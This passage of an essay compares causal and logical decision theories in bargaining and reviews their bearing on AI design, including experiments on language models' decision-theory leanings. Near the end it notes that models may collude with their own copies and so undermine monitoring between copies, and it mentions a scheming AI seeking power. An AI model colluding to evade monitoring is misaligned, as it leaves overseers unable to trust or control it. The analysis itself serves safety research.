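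FDT did less well in the other two games. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and random payoffs and accuracies, FDT took over in three of six runs. In a contest to guess two thirds of the average guess, FDT agents settled at about 78% of the population. Topper acknowledges that the CDT agents there were rather shallow, because they ignored one another when predicting the average.

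Topper concludes that FDT never does worse than CDT. In the prisoner's dilemma, the FDT agents win because they recognise and cooperate with one another. A program with no decision theory at all could do equally well by cooperating whenever the signal is "FDT" and defecting otherwise. The result therefore supports the behaviour FDT recommends, but it doesn't show that agents need FDT to arrive at it. It also doesn't address whether an LDT agent should demand $9.

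### One causal agent among ninety-nine logical agents

Topper's conclusion also depends on the signal. In *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, Yudkowsky (2016) discusses a tournament proposed by Wei Dai, in which 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas without access to each other's code.

Suppose mutual cooperation pays $2 each, mutual defection pays $1 each, and a lone defector gets $3 while the cooperator gets nothing. In a population of 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent, each agent plays every other agent once. The LDT agents can't tell which opponent is the CDT agent, so they must treat every opponent alike. Each LDT agent earns 98 × $2 = $196 if they all cooperate and 99 × $1 = $99 if they all defect, so they cooperate. The CDT agent defects against all of them and earns 99 × $3 = $297.

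The first of Yudkowsky's two replies is to add an agent called LDT-Prime, whose algorithm differs just enough from the others' that it doesn't see its decision as correlated with theirs. It would also defect and earn as much as the CDT agent, while still doing better than CDT on other problems. So the CDT agent's success doesn't come from anything specific to CDT.

The second reply is that the tournament is unfair, because an LDT agent faces 98 opponents whose moves mirror its own and the CDT agent faces none. Yudkowsky compares this to finding a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, a powerful predictor worked out whether the LDT algorithm would take the bill, and blew up an orphanage if the answer was yes. The CDT agent takes the bill and thinks the LDT agent foolish for leaving it, but the two agents face different choices because the predictor's action depended only on what the LDT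 algorithm would do.

Yudkowsky nevertheless concedes that the example technically refutes the claim that LDT agents win on a strictly wider class of fair problems than CDT agents, and that the tournament seems a natural situation. One reader objected that the LDT agents aren't losing, because cooperating earns them about twice what defecting would. That is a good defence of their choice, but it doesn't help them in an evolving population, where the higher-earning type spreads.

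Under Topper's payoffs, defection would spread to the whole population if nobody received any signal. When LDT agents make up a share f of the population and cooperate, they average 1 + 6f and the CDT agents average 4 + 6f. The CDT agents stay 3 points ahead and multiply until the LDT agents are down to half of the population. At that point the LDT agents expect no more than 4 from cooperating, so they start defecting too. Both types then earn 4, whereas the population averaged nearly 7 when almost all of its agents were LDT.

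The LDT-Prime reply makes this problem worse. If a slightly different algorithm can profit by defecting, LDT agents have to guard against variants of themselves as well as CDT agents. Readable code would solve both problems, because LDT agents could cooperate with each other and defect against any agent that exploited them. Wei Dai's example therefore shows that LDT agents can do worse than other agents when agents can't read each other's source code, but it doesn't undermine the claim about agents that can.

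### The Open Strategy Dictator Game

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* is an experiment with strategies that everyone can read. Participants submit a few paragraphs in ordinary English describing how their agent behaves. In each round, one agent is the dictator and divides a sum between itself and a recipient. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both strategies and makes the division that the dictator's strategy calls for. Every strategy plays every other, and payoffs are logarithmic, so a given amount is worth more to an agent that has received little.

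In an example tournament, strategies divided a sum of 60 units. One called "tiger" always takes everything, while "anti-exploiter" shares equally with anyone who aims for some kind of cooperation. Tiger left nothing for anti-exploiter in Round 9, and anti-exploiter left nothing for tiger when the roles were reversed in Round 4. In Round 29, anti-exploiter split the sum equally with a strategy called "conditional-cooperator".

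The treatment of "friend-to-all", which always divides equally, is more relevant to bullying. Friend-to-all gave tiger 30 units in *Round 14*. Anti-exploiter gave friend-to-all an equal share in *Round 33*, but conditional-cooperator gave it nothing in *Round 18*, because conditional-cooperator avoids subsidising those who don't reciprocate. "Hard-line", which punishes selfish strategies and anyone who is generous to them, also gave it nothing in *Round 6*. So friend-to-all lost out to some of the more cooperative strategies because they could read that it would share with them anyway.

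That resembles an LDT agent taking $9 from a CDT agent that is sure to give in, but the experiment is only weak evidence about the dispute. The LDT agent gets its $9 by threatening to refuse an unfair division, and the recipient here can't refuse because it has no move. A CDT dictator that cared only about its own share would keep everything, regardless of the recipient's strategy. None of these games tests how a CDT agent responds to a demand.

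A commenter warned that the tournament could become a contest in writing text that persuades the language model to be generous. The organiser's side replied that someone reviews the submissions by hand and rejects clear attempts at manipulation, but subtler wording could still influence the model.

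## Whether winning the bargain shows that the theory is right

Suppose an LDT Responder gets $9 from a CDT Proposer. Defenders of LDT count this as evidence that LDT is the correct theory of rational choice. Critics reply that it shows only that stubbornness is a useful disposition, and they argue that useful dispositions can lead to irrational acts.

The ultimatum game is an awkward test of the two theories, because when an LDT Responder's plan to refuse low offers works, the Responder never does anything that CDT forbids. It accepts $9, as a CDT Responder would. The theories disagree about whether to accept $1, but an LDT Responder gets that offer only if the Proposer has made a mistake. The dispute is therefore whether it can be rational to refuse $1 because being ready to refuse it usually earns the Responder more.

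### The case for counting the money

Arbital points out that the opponent responds only to behaviour. A Proposer that has read the Responder's code offers $9 to any program that refuses anything lower, however the program reaches its decisions. Defenders of CDT sometimes complain that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has chosen to punish rational people. Arbital argues that this complaint is less persuasive when applied to the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, who has an ordinary selfish reason to leave behind anyone who won't pay. A Proposer likewise has an ordinary selfish reason to offer $1 to a Responder that will accept it.

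Arbital also argues from consistency. An LDT agent never wishes to bind its later self, while a CDT agent may pay for a restriction and then pay again to remove it. Economists would normally call someone irrational for paying $1 to throw a switch and another $1 to throw it back. In bargaining, though, they have become used to studying separately what rational agents do and what those agents wish they could commit to doing. Arbital's imagined LDT agent objects, "If a choice pattern is useful, it's not irrational!" Arbital finds it suspicious that one simple rule seems to cover so much of what rational agents wish they could commit to.

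Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would be great news for a parent to learn that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They add that it would be strange if parents had reason to hide the textbooks that taught the correct theory.

An LDT agent that refuses a dollar does not believe that refusing will change the offer. Arbital's defence is that no real world exists in which the agent's algorithm gives an answer other than the one it actually gives. Imagining such worlds is a tool for choosing, so the agent may imagine them in whatever way makes it richest. A causal theorist will deny that the agent may choose how to imagine them, because the Responder can see the offer and knows that it will have a dollar if it says yes.

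### The dollar on the table

Schwarz asks what someone should do if a single $1 payment would stop a blackmailer from ruining them. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions very reliably but not perfectly, and the victim will never face a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it. Likewise, a Responder who has been offered $1 can no longer choose to receive $9.

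Schwarz adds that whether FDT agents do better depends on how one measures success. One can compare what two Responders get from the same offer:

| Offer received | Accept everything | Refuse below $9 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $0 |
| $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $9 | $9 | $9 |

On this measure, accepting everything is never worse. But the two Responders don't usually receive the same offers. Suppose the Proposer identifies the Responder's policy correctly 99% of the time, and otherwise makes the offer meant for the other policy. Accepting everything then averages 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $9, or $1.08. Refusing everything below $9 averages 0.99 × $9, or $8.91.

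Schwarz grants that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on an average of this kind. But Schwarz prefers to compare theories across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and admits having no proof that this test is better. Defenders of LDT have no neutral proof for their test either. The two sides disagree about whether the offers an agent's policy attracts should count in the agent's favor, as they do in the average.

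FDT agents can also do badly when nobody is trying to punish them for following FDT. In another of Schwarz's cases, a person knows that having a child would make their life miserable, and believes that their father followed FDT when he faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, this person would probably never have been born. They value even a miserable existence, so FDT recommends having the child, and they end up much worse off than a CDT agent would.

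An agent also doesn't need LDT to win $9. Schwarz suggests that a CDT agent with a sense of pride could resist blackmail, much as a CDT Responder that hates low offers can hold out for a larger share. Defenders of LDT can fairly answer that these feelings change what the agent wants. The approach doesn't help a CDT agent that wants only money.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, turns the objection into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. Refusing a dollar violates this principle. In MacAskill's more dramatic example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she expected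 the agent to take the right box. FDT recommends the left box, even though the agent is the last person in the universe and its choice can't affect any later dealings.

Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, replied that one should judge the choice by the probabilities that held before the predictor filled the boxes. A policy of taking the left box almost always saves $100 and burns the agent to death once in 10²⁴ cases. It is the better policy unless that death is worse than losing $10²⁶. Demski also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. MacAskill sees no reason for an agent to judge by beliefs it held before it saw the bomb.

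Refusing a dollar looks worse when compared with the bomb case, which has the same structure but a far greater loss. Most people in the experiment that Yudkowsky cites refused $1, and few observers would call them insane. But they may have been angry, which would give them a reason to refuse that CDT allows.

### Good rules and right acts

MacAskill thinks that much of the argument from utility confuses a standard for judging acts with a method for deciding what to do. In chess, the winner is whoever delivers checkmate, but a player who wants to win does better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, CDT is a standard for judging acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which method of deciding would earn an agent the most over its life. MacAskill argues that the answer depends on the world. For example, FDT would be a bad method in a world that burned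 its followers at the stake. In the actual world, he thinks, the best method would be a collection of rough rules that resembled none of the theories.

MacAskill instead proposes applying CDT to everything, including acts, rules and characters. It could then be right to be disposed to refuse a dollar, even though refusing it is the wrong act. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* uses the same distinction to explain why a CDT agent can envy a richer rival without admitting a mistake. In Newcomb's problem, the agent envies the disposition that led the predictor to fill the box, but would still like to take both boxes. In the ultimatum game, it would like the Proposer to expect a refusal, but would still accept a dollar if offered one.

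This position is consistent and explains the $9 without giving up CDT. But it implies that an agent must be ready to act wrongly to have the right disposition. Philosophers were debating whether to accept that implication long before anyone proposed LDT.

### Gauthier on promises and threats

Levinstein and Soares name the philosopher David Gauthier among those who had proposed ideas related to FDT. His *Morals by agreement* (1986) contrasts *straightforward maximisers*, who always do what is best for themselves, with *constrained maximisers*, who carry out fair joint plans even when cheating would pay. Constrained maximisers can expect to do better because others will make agreements with them.

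Gauthier also argues for being choosy about agreements. Koons (1994) explains in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* that a *narrowly compliant* agent joins a cooperative scheme only if its own share is at least fair, while a *broadly compliant* agent will settle for less. If $5 is fair, the narrowly compliant agent refuses a $1 offer, much as an LDT agent would. The definition of narrow compliance allows it to take $9, but Gauthier's account of justice doesn't, because it requires people to act on a fair plan when they can.

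Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, works out when it is rational to keep a commitment. In his example, two farmers will each do better if they help with each other's harvest. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by returning the favour. The neighbour can detect insincerity and will help only if the first farmer intends to return the help. If rational people never return help when doing so no longer benefits them, the first farmer can't sincerely promise to, and both must harvest alone.

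Gauthier's solution is that keeping a commitment is rational if it leaves the agent better off than if they had never made one. The farmer should therefore return the help. Gauthier applies the same test to a puzzle in which a donor will pay someone $1 million for sincerely intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes one day of illness, and the donor pays before it is time to drink. Gauthier says the person should drink, because a day's illness and $1 million are better than neither.

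The test gives a different result for threats, because a person who carries out a failed threat normally ends up worse off than if they had never made it. Gauthier concludes that carrying out such a threat is irrational, and withdraws his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. The table applies the test to two of the cases that LDT treats alike.

| | Hitchhiker who has reached the city | Responder offered $1 despite its policy |
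|---|---|---|
| Keeps the commitment | Pays $1,000 | Gets nothing |
| Breaks the commitment | Pays nothing | Gets $1 |
| Had never made it | Left in the desert | Gets $1 |
| Rational choice on Gauthier's test | Pay | Accept the dollar |

Someone can find LDT convincing about the hitchhiker and still reject its answer about the dollar. The hitchhiker keeps a promise that worked, but the Responder carries out a threat that failed, so LDT's success in the first case only weakly supports its answer in the second.

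Gauthier allows an exception for general policies. Suppose a Responder refuses everything below $9 in ten bargains. Nine Proposers offer $9, and the tenth misreads the code and offers $1. If the Responder refuses, it finishes with $81, whereas a policy of accepting everything would have earned it $10. The refusal policy has left it better off despite the failure, so the refusal could be rational on Gauthier's test. The exception can therefore cover an LDT agent that bargains often, but not one that bargains once and is misread.

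### Parfit's reply

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One has a bomb and uses threats to enslave the other. The victim acquires a disposition to ignore all threats, which should end the slavery. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless the victim hands over a coconut. Parfit thinks the victim should hand it over.

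If the disposition to ignore threats has turned out to be a mistake, Gauthier's test also supports giving up the coconut. Parfit therefore changes the story so that ignoring threats once saved the victim's life, and adds that a rescue party has just landed. The disposition has still done more good than harm overall, so by Gauthier's test the victim should keep the coconut and die. If Gauthier instead requires the disposition to be useful at the moment of acting, his test no longer supports keeping promises. Trustworthiness helps people make agreements, but it may be only a burden when the time comes to keep them. Once in the city, the hitchhiker would have no reason to hand over the $1,000.

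Parfit also denies that the benefits of believing a theory of rationality can make it true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless they are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but false. This is a good answer to the parent who hopes a daughter will believe in FDT, since the parent's hope is about what would benefit her.

It is a weaker answer to Gauthier's main argument. Gauthier agrees that beliefs must be true, not just useful, but thinks that acts have no comparable standard apart from the agent's aims. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it best serves those aims, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it recommends. Arbital similarly says that CDT's defenders beg the question by assuming that rational agents must reason about causes. Neither side can settle this by comparing payoffs,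 because they disagree about whether the standard applies to single acts or to ways of choosing them.

Parfit's remaining objection is that Gauthier's view counts too many acts as rational. In Schelling's robbery case, the man who took a drug to make himself immune to threats then beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber already knows what the drug does, so these acts achieve nothing. On Gauthier's view they would still be rational, because they come from a useful disposition.

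LDT doesn't have this consequence. The robber is responding to the drug, and nothing he does depends on what happens to the manuscripts, so an LDT agent that could still choose would leave them alone. Refusing a $1 offer is different, because the Proposer's choice depends on how the Responder would answer it. LDT may even avoid death by coconut. If the victim can tell that the threat is a genuine lapse, which no policy could have prevented, giving in is like yielding to a natural $9 rock. But if bombers can fake lapses, an LDT agent may have to refuse, and Parfit's objection then applies in full.

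### Whether LDT answers a different question

MacAskill suspects that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT. One could develop this thought by leaving the question of which acts are rational to decision theory and treating LDT as a theory of commitment. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent should commit itself before a prediction is made if that would help. It could therefore make a single commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. From then on it would behave much like an FDT agent, and could refuse a dollar while admitting that the refusal was irrational.

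This removes the dispute about what to call the refusal, but a CDT agent's sweeping commitment has the same gap as son-of-CDT, because it doesn't cover predictions made before it took effect. A Proposer that had read the agent's code before then would still offer it $1, but would offer an LDT Responder $9. Supporters of the commitment reading say that people needn't worry about this, because nobody has predicted them closely enough to tell the difference. That argument doesn't apply to programs whose code others have already read.

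Calling LDT a theory of commitment makes its advice easier to accept, but it doesn't tell two LDT agents which division of $10 to commit to.

### A bet that CDT pays to lose

A CDT agent that gives up $9 still gains a dollar, so one can argue that it made the best of a bad situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) accept that earning less than a rival proves little. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, they therefore describe a problem in which a CDT agent could keep its money but chooses to lose some, which makes it harder to argue that the agent made the best of its situation.

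A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. A box the buyer chooses contains $3 only a quarter of the time, so it is worth $0.75 on average, and the buyer loses an average of $0.25.

A CDT buyer treats the boxes' contents as fixed. The seller can't have predicted that it would buy both boxes, so at least one of them contains money. The buyer must therefore give one of the boxes at least a 50% chance of containing $3. That box seems worth at least $1.50, for a profit of at least 50 cents, so CDT recommends buying it. Once it has paid, the buyer agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

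Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind itself to refuse the boxes, and it foresees that it will buy one and lose 25 cents on average. It therefore pays the 20 cents, although it could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

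The seller needs only a slight edge in prediction. If she were right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The CDT buyer would still expect to gain at least 5 cents, but the seller would make about 5.5 cents on average. A buyer might avoid the loss by tossing an unpredictable coin, but ordinary CDT doesn't require this, and a seller who could see the toss could respond by emptying the boxes. A deterministic program can't surprise a seller who has read its code. Defenders of CDT can still argue that such cases don't matter, or amend the theory so that it requires randomising.

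Levinstein and Soares describe a similar loss. A traveller can stay in Damascus for free or flee to Aleppo for $1, and Death, a perfect predictor, will be waiting in whichever city the traveller chooses. On a leading version of CDT, the traveller tosses a coin and flees just under half the time, even though fleeing costs $1 and doesn't prevent death.

These examples are better evidence against CDT than the $9 bargain is, but they support a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. They show that someone who can predict a CDT agent may be able to take its money. They don't show that refusing a $1 offer is rational. They also don't show that LDT is the right replacement for CDT, because an evidential decision theorist would decline the boxes too. The seller doesn't need LDT either, since a CDT seller would run the same scheme.

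### Whether bullying is a defect

Some people think something must be wrong with an agent that takes $9 from an opponent that can't resist. They could mean that bullying is bad for the bully, or that it is wrong even if the bully gains from it.

LDT agents have no general preference for cooperation, a point Soares has stressed against people who expect them to be friendly. In Newcomb's problem, an LDT agent takes one box because the predictor's action depends on its choice. With the usual prizes, the predictor only needs to be right more than 50.05% of the time. If someone filled the boxes without regard to what the agent would do, it would take both. It also defects against a rock marked "cooperate". A CDT agent that accepts any offer is much like the rock, because it cooperates however badly the other side treats it.

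Bullying can still be a mistake on these terms if other agents respond to it. Suppose that 10% of an LDT agent's opponents are weak and give in to any demand. The rest will split $10 equally with it, but only if it also splits equally with the weak. Sharing with everyone earns an average of $5 per bargain. Bullying earns $9 from each weak opponent and nothing from the others, an average of 90 cents. An LDT agent that understood this would share. It would go back to bullying if the weak made up more than 5/9 of its opponents, so the weak are protected only while enough other agents refuse to share with a bully.

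A more serious prudential objection is that the rule that lets an LDT agent bully others also lets others bully it. An agent using the formula that wins $9 from a CDT agent gives in to Arbital's clever player, who reacts to the agent's choice of policy. A defender who judges theories by whether they win has to count that loss too.

The moral objection to bullying doesn't favour CDT, because it is an objection to what the bully wants, and both theories take an agent's goals as given. A selfish CDT Proposer also keeps $9 when it meets a Responder that will accept $1. Neither theory requires an agent to care about anyone else, but an agent following either one could value fairness for its own sake.

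It is more damaging to Gauthier, who hoped to show that rational people have reason to be moral even when it requires them to give something up. If that reason comes from the benefits of cooperation, it is weakest towards people who have nothing to offer and no power to refuse, and they are the ones who most need moral protection.

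## Whether it is a reason not to build AI on causal decision theory

The 2018 exchange between Yudkowsky and Cohen began as a dispute about AI design. Cohen thought an aligned superintelligent causal decision theorist (one with the goals its builders meant it to have) had a greater than 99% chance of bringing about an "existential win", roughly a secure long-term future for humanity. If so, researchers could leave decision theory alone and work on other problems, such as how an AI's goals should carry over when its picture of the world changes. Yudkowsky answered with the argument about refusing anything below $9.99, but he didn't conclude that nobody should ever build a CDT system.

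### A causal system for a limited task

Yudkowsky thinks the first AI with general abilities should have the one limited job of stopping the next, unaligned AI from destroying the world a few months later. He accepts that a CDT system could plausibly do this if it thought only about things fairly near in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every domain, and was not free to modify itself, so that the first two limits stayed in place.

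These limits matter because a demand works on a CDT agent only if the agent foresees it. A system that never thinks about distant or improbable agents has no reason to build a successor that gives in to their demands.

Without the limits, Yudkowsky expects the system and its descendants to lose nearly all the gains from trade to any LDT agents they meet. He therefore considers CDT unsuitable for ambitious projects such as coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for an AI that does what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. But he advises against trying that with a first AI, so his objection to CDT applies mainly to later, more ambitious systems.

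He also thinks the builders of a limited CDT system should understand LDT, so that they know what to restrict. He compares this to choosing between two methods of sorting a list. He would trust a programmer who understood quicksort but chose the simpler mergesort because it was easier to debug. He would have less trust in one who chose mergesort because it was the best method they could understand.

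### Cohen's first mover

Cohen replied that a CDT agent can be exploited only if some other agent is able to exploit it. Cohen argued that the first superintelligence, if nothing limited it, would gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from building a serious rival. Even a more limited AI would count as a success, by Cohen's standard, only if it could do the same, and Cohen held that once designers know how to build such an AI, a better decision theory adds nothing. Cohen admitted that relying on this argument would concede a good deal, since it doesn't rule out that an LDT agent could exploit a CDT agent if the two met.

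Cohen gave further reasons in a post recommending building a causal decision theorist, and in the comments on it. A CDT agent would soon build a better agent and shut itself off, so its flaws would matter only briefly. If FDT does well in this world, the successor should look a lot like an FDT agent. Cohen thought an aligned FDT agent would probably be fine too, but nobody has fully defined one, which counts in favour of CDT.

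The inherited exception weakens the point about successors, because son-of-CDT still gives in to demands that its code could not have influenced. The point that FDT is unfinished is stronger. Suppose everything an AI values depends on one bargain, in which it would get $5 from an equal split but only $1 if an LDT agent exploited it. If the chance of exploitation is x, using CDT reduces the AI's expected payoff by a fraction 0.8x. If an unfinished theory adds a chance y of losing everything, CDT is better whenever y is greater than 0.8x. With a 1% chance of exploitation, an extra 0.8% chance of disaster would cancel the advantage of switching.

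### Which future each side needs

Cohen's conclusion holds only if one aligned AI gets far enough ahead to prevent rivals, keeps preventing them, and never deals with an agent that arose beyond its reach. An AI on Earth can't stop another civilisation from building an LDT agent, and Yudkowsky's earliest warnings about CDT's descendants concerned an alien AI. If several developers reach superintelligence at about the same time, the first-mover argument fails on Earth as well.

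Yudkowsky's conclusion requires an LDT agent that the CDT system can neither overpower nor prevent from existing. That agent must also be able to predict the system and recognise its successors, which would be hard for an alien AI with no evidence about the system's source code.

A commenter on Cohen's post described a loss that could occur without a hostile agent. Suppose reality contains many regions that can't affect one another, and some of them contain agents that reason like the AI. An FDT agent might do something those agents value, because its choice is correlated with theirs and it benefits when they do the same. A CDT agent and its successors would never do this. If most of the value an AI could create lies in such regions, building on CDT would lose nearly all of it.

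Cohen denied that anyone can affect those regions. He argued that choosing a decision procedure changes which algorithm a brain runs, but not what any algorithm outputs, and that nobody can change mathematics. On this view, even 0.1% of AI safety resources would be too much to spend on the question. Asked about a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, Cohen admitted that he would defect, though he would rather be someone who cooperated. A critic agreed that nobody can change mathematics but said they would cooperate anyway.

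Forecasts can't settle that part of the dispute, because the lost value counts against CDT only for someone who already thinks an agent should consider non-causal connections.

### Simulating an opponent for too long

Wei Dai worries less about an AI choosing CDT or son-of-CDT than about it doing bad philosophy and making a subtler mistake. For example, it might weaken its bargaining position by simulating another agent for too long.

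An opponent that expected this could win a commitment race by committing to $9 in the demand game, leaving the AI to name $1. Replacing CDT would not remove the danger. An LDT agent could make the same mistake, because the LDT formula doesn't specify how long to study an opponent before choosing a policy.

Wei Dai would prefer a superhuman AI to use its computing power for philosophy, looking for flaws in decision theories before it relies heavily on any of them. Yudkowsky objected to this kind of plan in 2012. He thought philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, not because the calculation is too long for a human. Someone who knew the procedure could probably find the answer with fairly little computation. He compared the plan to a program that supposedly needs a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

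One defender of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work wrote that its main purpose was never to stop people from building CDT into AI. CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) both give strange advice in some cases, which suggests that researchers misunderstand something basic about how decisions work. On this account, the $9 bargain is a sign of that misunderstanding and could be worth studying even if no AI ever faced it.

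### Whether an AI would repair its own decision theory

A self-improving AI that can replace its other flawed parts might also be able to replace a bad decision theory. In a recent LessWrong discussion, someone asked why early researchers thought they had to solve decision theory first. One participant answered that self-modifying agents can settle on different decision theories, depending on where they start, and that CDT agents turn into son-of-CDT, not FDT. Becoming more capable therefore wouldn't necessarily lead an AI to the theory its makers wanted, just as it wouldn't necessarily give the AI the right goals.

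Another participant thought decision theories were more like values than like beliefs about facts. Intelligent agents that start with CDT may rewrite themselves differently from those that start with EDT, and the two may never converge. Designers could respond by building AIs that avoid acting on decision theories people might reject on reflection, and that help people work out which theory they accept.

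A third participant thought this extremely unlikely, because greater intelligence should reliably lead agents to cooperate with copies of themselves. They compared decision theory to probability, where people with different starting beliefs often converge, though not always, since someone who gives a claim zero probability will never come to believe it. The participant guessed that nearly all actual minds would fall into one class of decision theories, but admitted that nobody had studied this.

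The example of copies supports the sceptics more than it may seem to, because son-of-CDT still defects against copies made before the agent rewrote itself. A commenter on *Can you control the past* therefore thought a CDT agent was "born with too dumb of a prior" to fix itself.

That conclusion assumes that the agent uses CDT to decide whether to replace CDT. Wei Dai distinguishes this from ordinary philosophical reasoning. An agent that asks which code would have the best effects will write son-of-CDT, but if it asks which theory is correct, an argument might persuade it to abandon CDT even if doing so had no useful effect. Whether AIs converge may therefore depend on whether their philosophical views can change how they act.

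### Training Kimi on copies of itself

Current language models can discuss these theories, and their training may affect which one they prefer. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies algorithms that learn how much each action is worth when the reward also depends on the program's policy. According to a commenter on Redwood Research's blog, the paper shows that these algorithms can settle only on a policy whose actions are still the best available after the environment has responded to it. In Newcomb's problem that means taking both boxes, and against a copy it means defecting. In some other problems, the algorithms never settle on a policy.

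*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) tested whether training of this kind also changes a model's opinions. The experimenters told Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, that it was playing one round against another instance of itself with the same instructions. In the basic game, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

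Training used 32 versions of the game, each with its own story, such as two market stalls setting prices. At every step, Kimi produced 16 answers to each version. The experimenters scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

This method favours defection even though mutual cooperation scores higher than mutual defection. If 90% of a large group cooperates, a cooperator averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 points and a defector averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Training makes defection more likely because defectors score above the group average of 0.9. After 70 steps, nearly every answer was a defection and the average score was close to zero.

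Kimi's stated opinions changed too. Asked 1,000 times for the correct decision theory, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On a set of 130 questions about decision-theoretic attitudes, 24 answers moved from EDT's side to CDT's and only 2 moved the other way. The net change was about 32% of the answers that had originally favoured EDT alone. Some other questions gave mixed results:

| Question | Answer counted | Before training | After training |
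|---|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate with a twin? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Given that most LessWrong users take one box, do you favour EDT or CDT? | CDT | 11.8% | 25.4% |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in this game? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In the last case, Kimi's reasoning tended to lead it to the LessWrong view that cooperation is rational, so its new position depended on how the experimenters asked the question.

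The experimenters chose a very simple setting so that the effect would be easy to detect. They think companies are very unlikely to train released models on games so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma, and they expect more general training to push models towards CDT less strongly and less consistently. Further training might also easily reverse the effect. One commenter argued that LDT would probably recommend defecting in this setting as well. EDT doesn't always recommend cooperating either, because a model that already knew exactly how often it cooperates would learn nothing about its copy from its own choice. The defections are therefore weaker evidence of a move towards CDT than the changed opinions are.

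The incentive would reverse if each copy received the pair's total as its score. Cooperating would then raise a copy's score from 1 to 2 if the other cooperated, and from 0 to 1 if the other defected. The experimenters think AI companies probably score teams of agents this way.

Some commenters expected commercial pressure to solve the problem, since companies want their agents to work together. Another replied that son-of-CDT would meet all of those needs, so companies would have no reason to go further. Another thought that rewarding cooperation would push models towards EDT or FDT anyway because, of the theories models already know, those are the ones that recommend cooperating with a twin.

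### What current models favour

The attitude questions come from DTBench, a test developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Epoch AI, another 407 questions have correct answers and test whether a model understands decision theory. Random guessing would score 40% on those. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 scored 98%.

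Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that models with a better understanding of decision theory tend to agree more with EDT, and that giving models more computing time increases both understanding and agreement. The benchmark's team found a correlation of 0.97 between understanding and rejecting CDT's answers among Anthropic's models, but only 0.55 among OpenAI's. The cause is unclear, but it could be better reasoning or training data influenced by LessWrong.

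The test can't easily distinguish EDT from FDT, because they agree on most of its questions. Anthropic therefore looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their answer over CDT's. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. This suggests that the model leans towards FDT, though no expert had labelled which answers FDT recommends, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested.

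FDT doesn't explain all of Claude Opus 4.7's answers. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a member of the benchmark's team examined 17 questions on which the model didn't fully side with EDT, after removing 16 that also measured something else. On 13 of the 17, FDT and EDT give the same answer, so the model departed from both.

Models' stated preferences also depend on the prompt. The Kimi experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each which decision theory is correct, and both named FDT every time. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* informally polled the major models and found that all of them took one box in Newcomb's problem. But another tester found that Fable took both boxes until the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Models may partly be giving the answer they expect the questioner to want, so endorsing FDT in conversation is weak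 evidence that a model would refuse a low offer.

A leaning towards FDT or EDT could also create risks. Anthropic notes that models inclined towards EDT may be better at cooperating with their copies without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. The Kimi experimenters add that a scheming AI might find some ways of seizing power harder if it followed CDT. But they also think CDT agents may be more likely to fight turf wars with each other, and may miss forms of cooperation that could prevent the worst outcomes. Developers may therefore prefer different decision theories depending on whether they mainly need their AIs to bargain well with strangers or to monitor each other.
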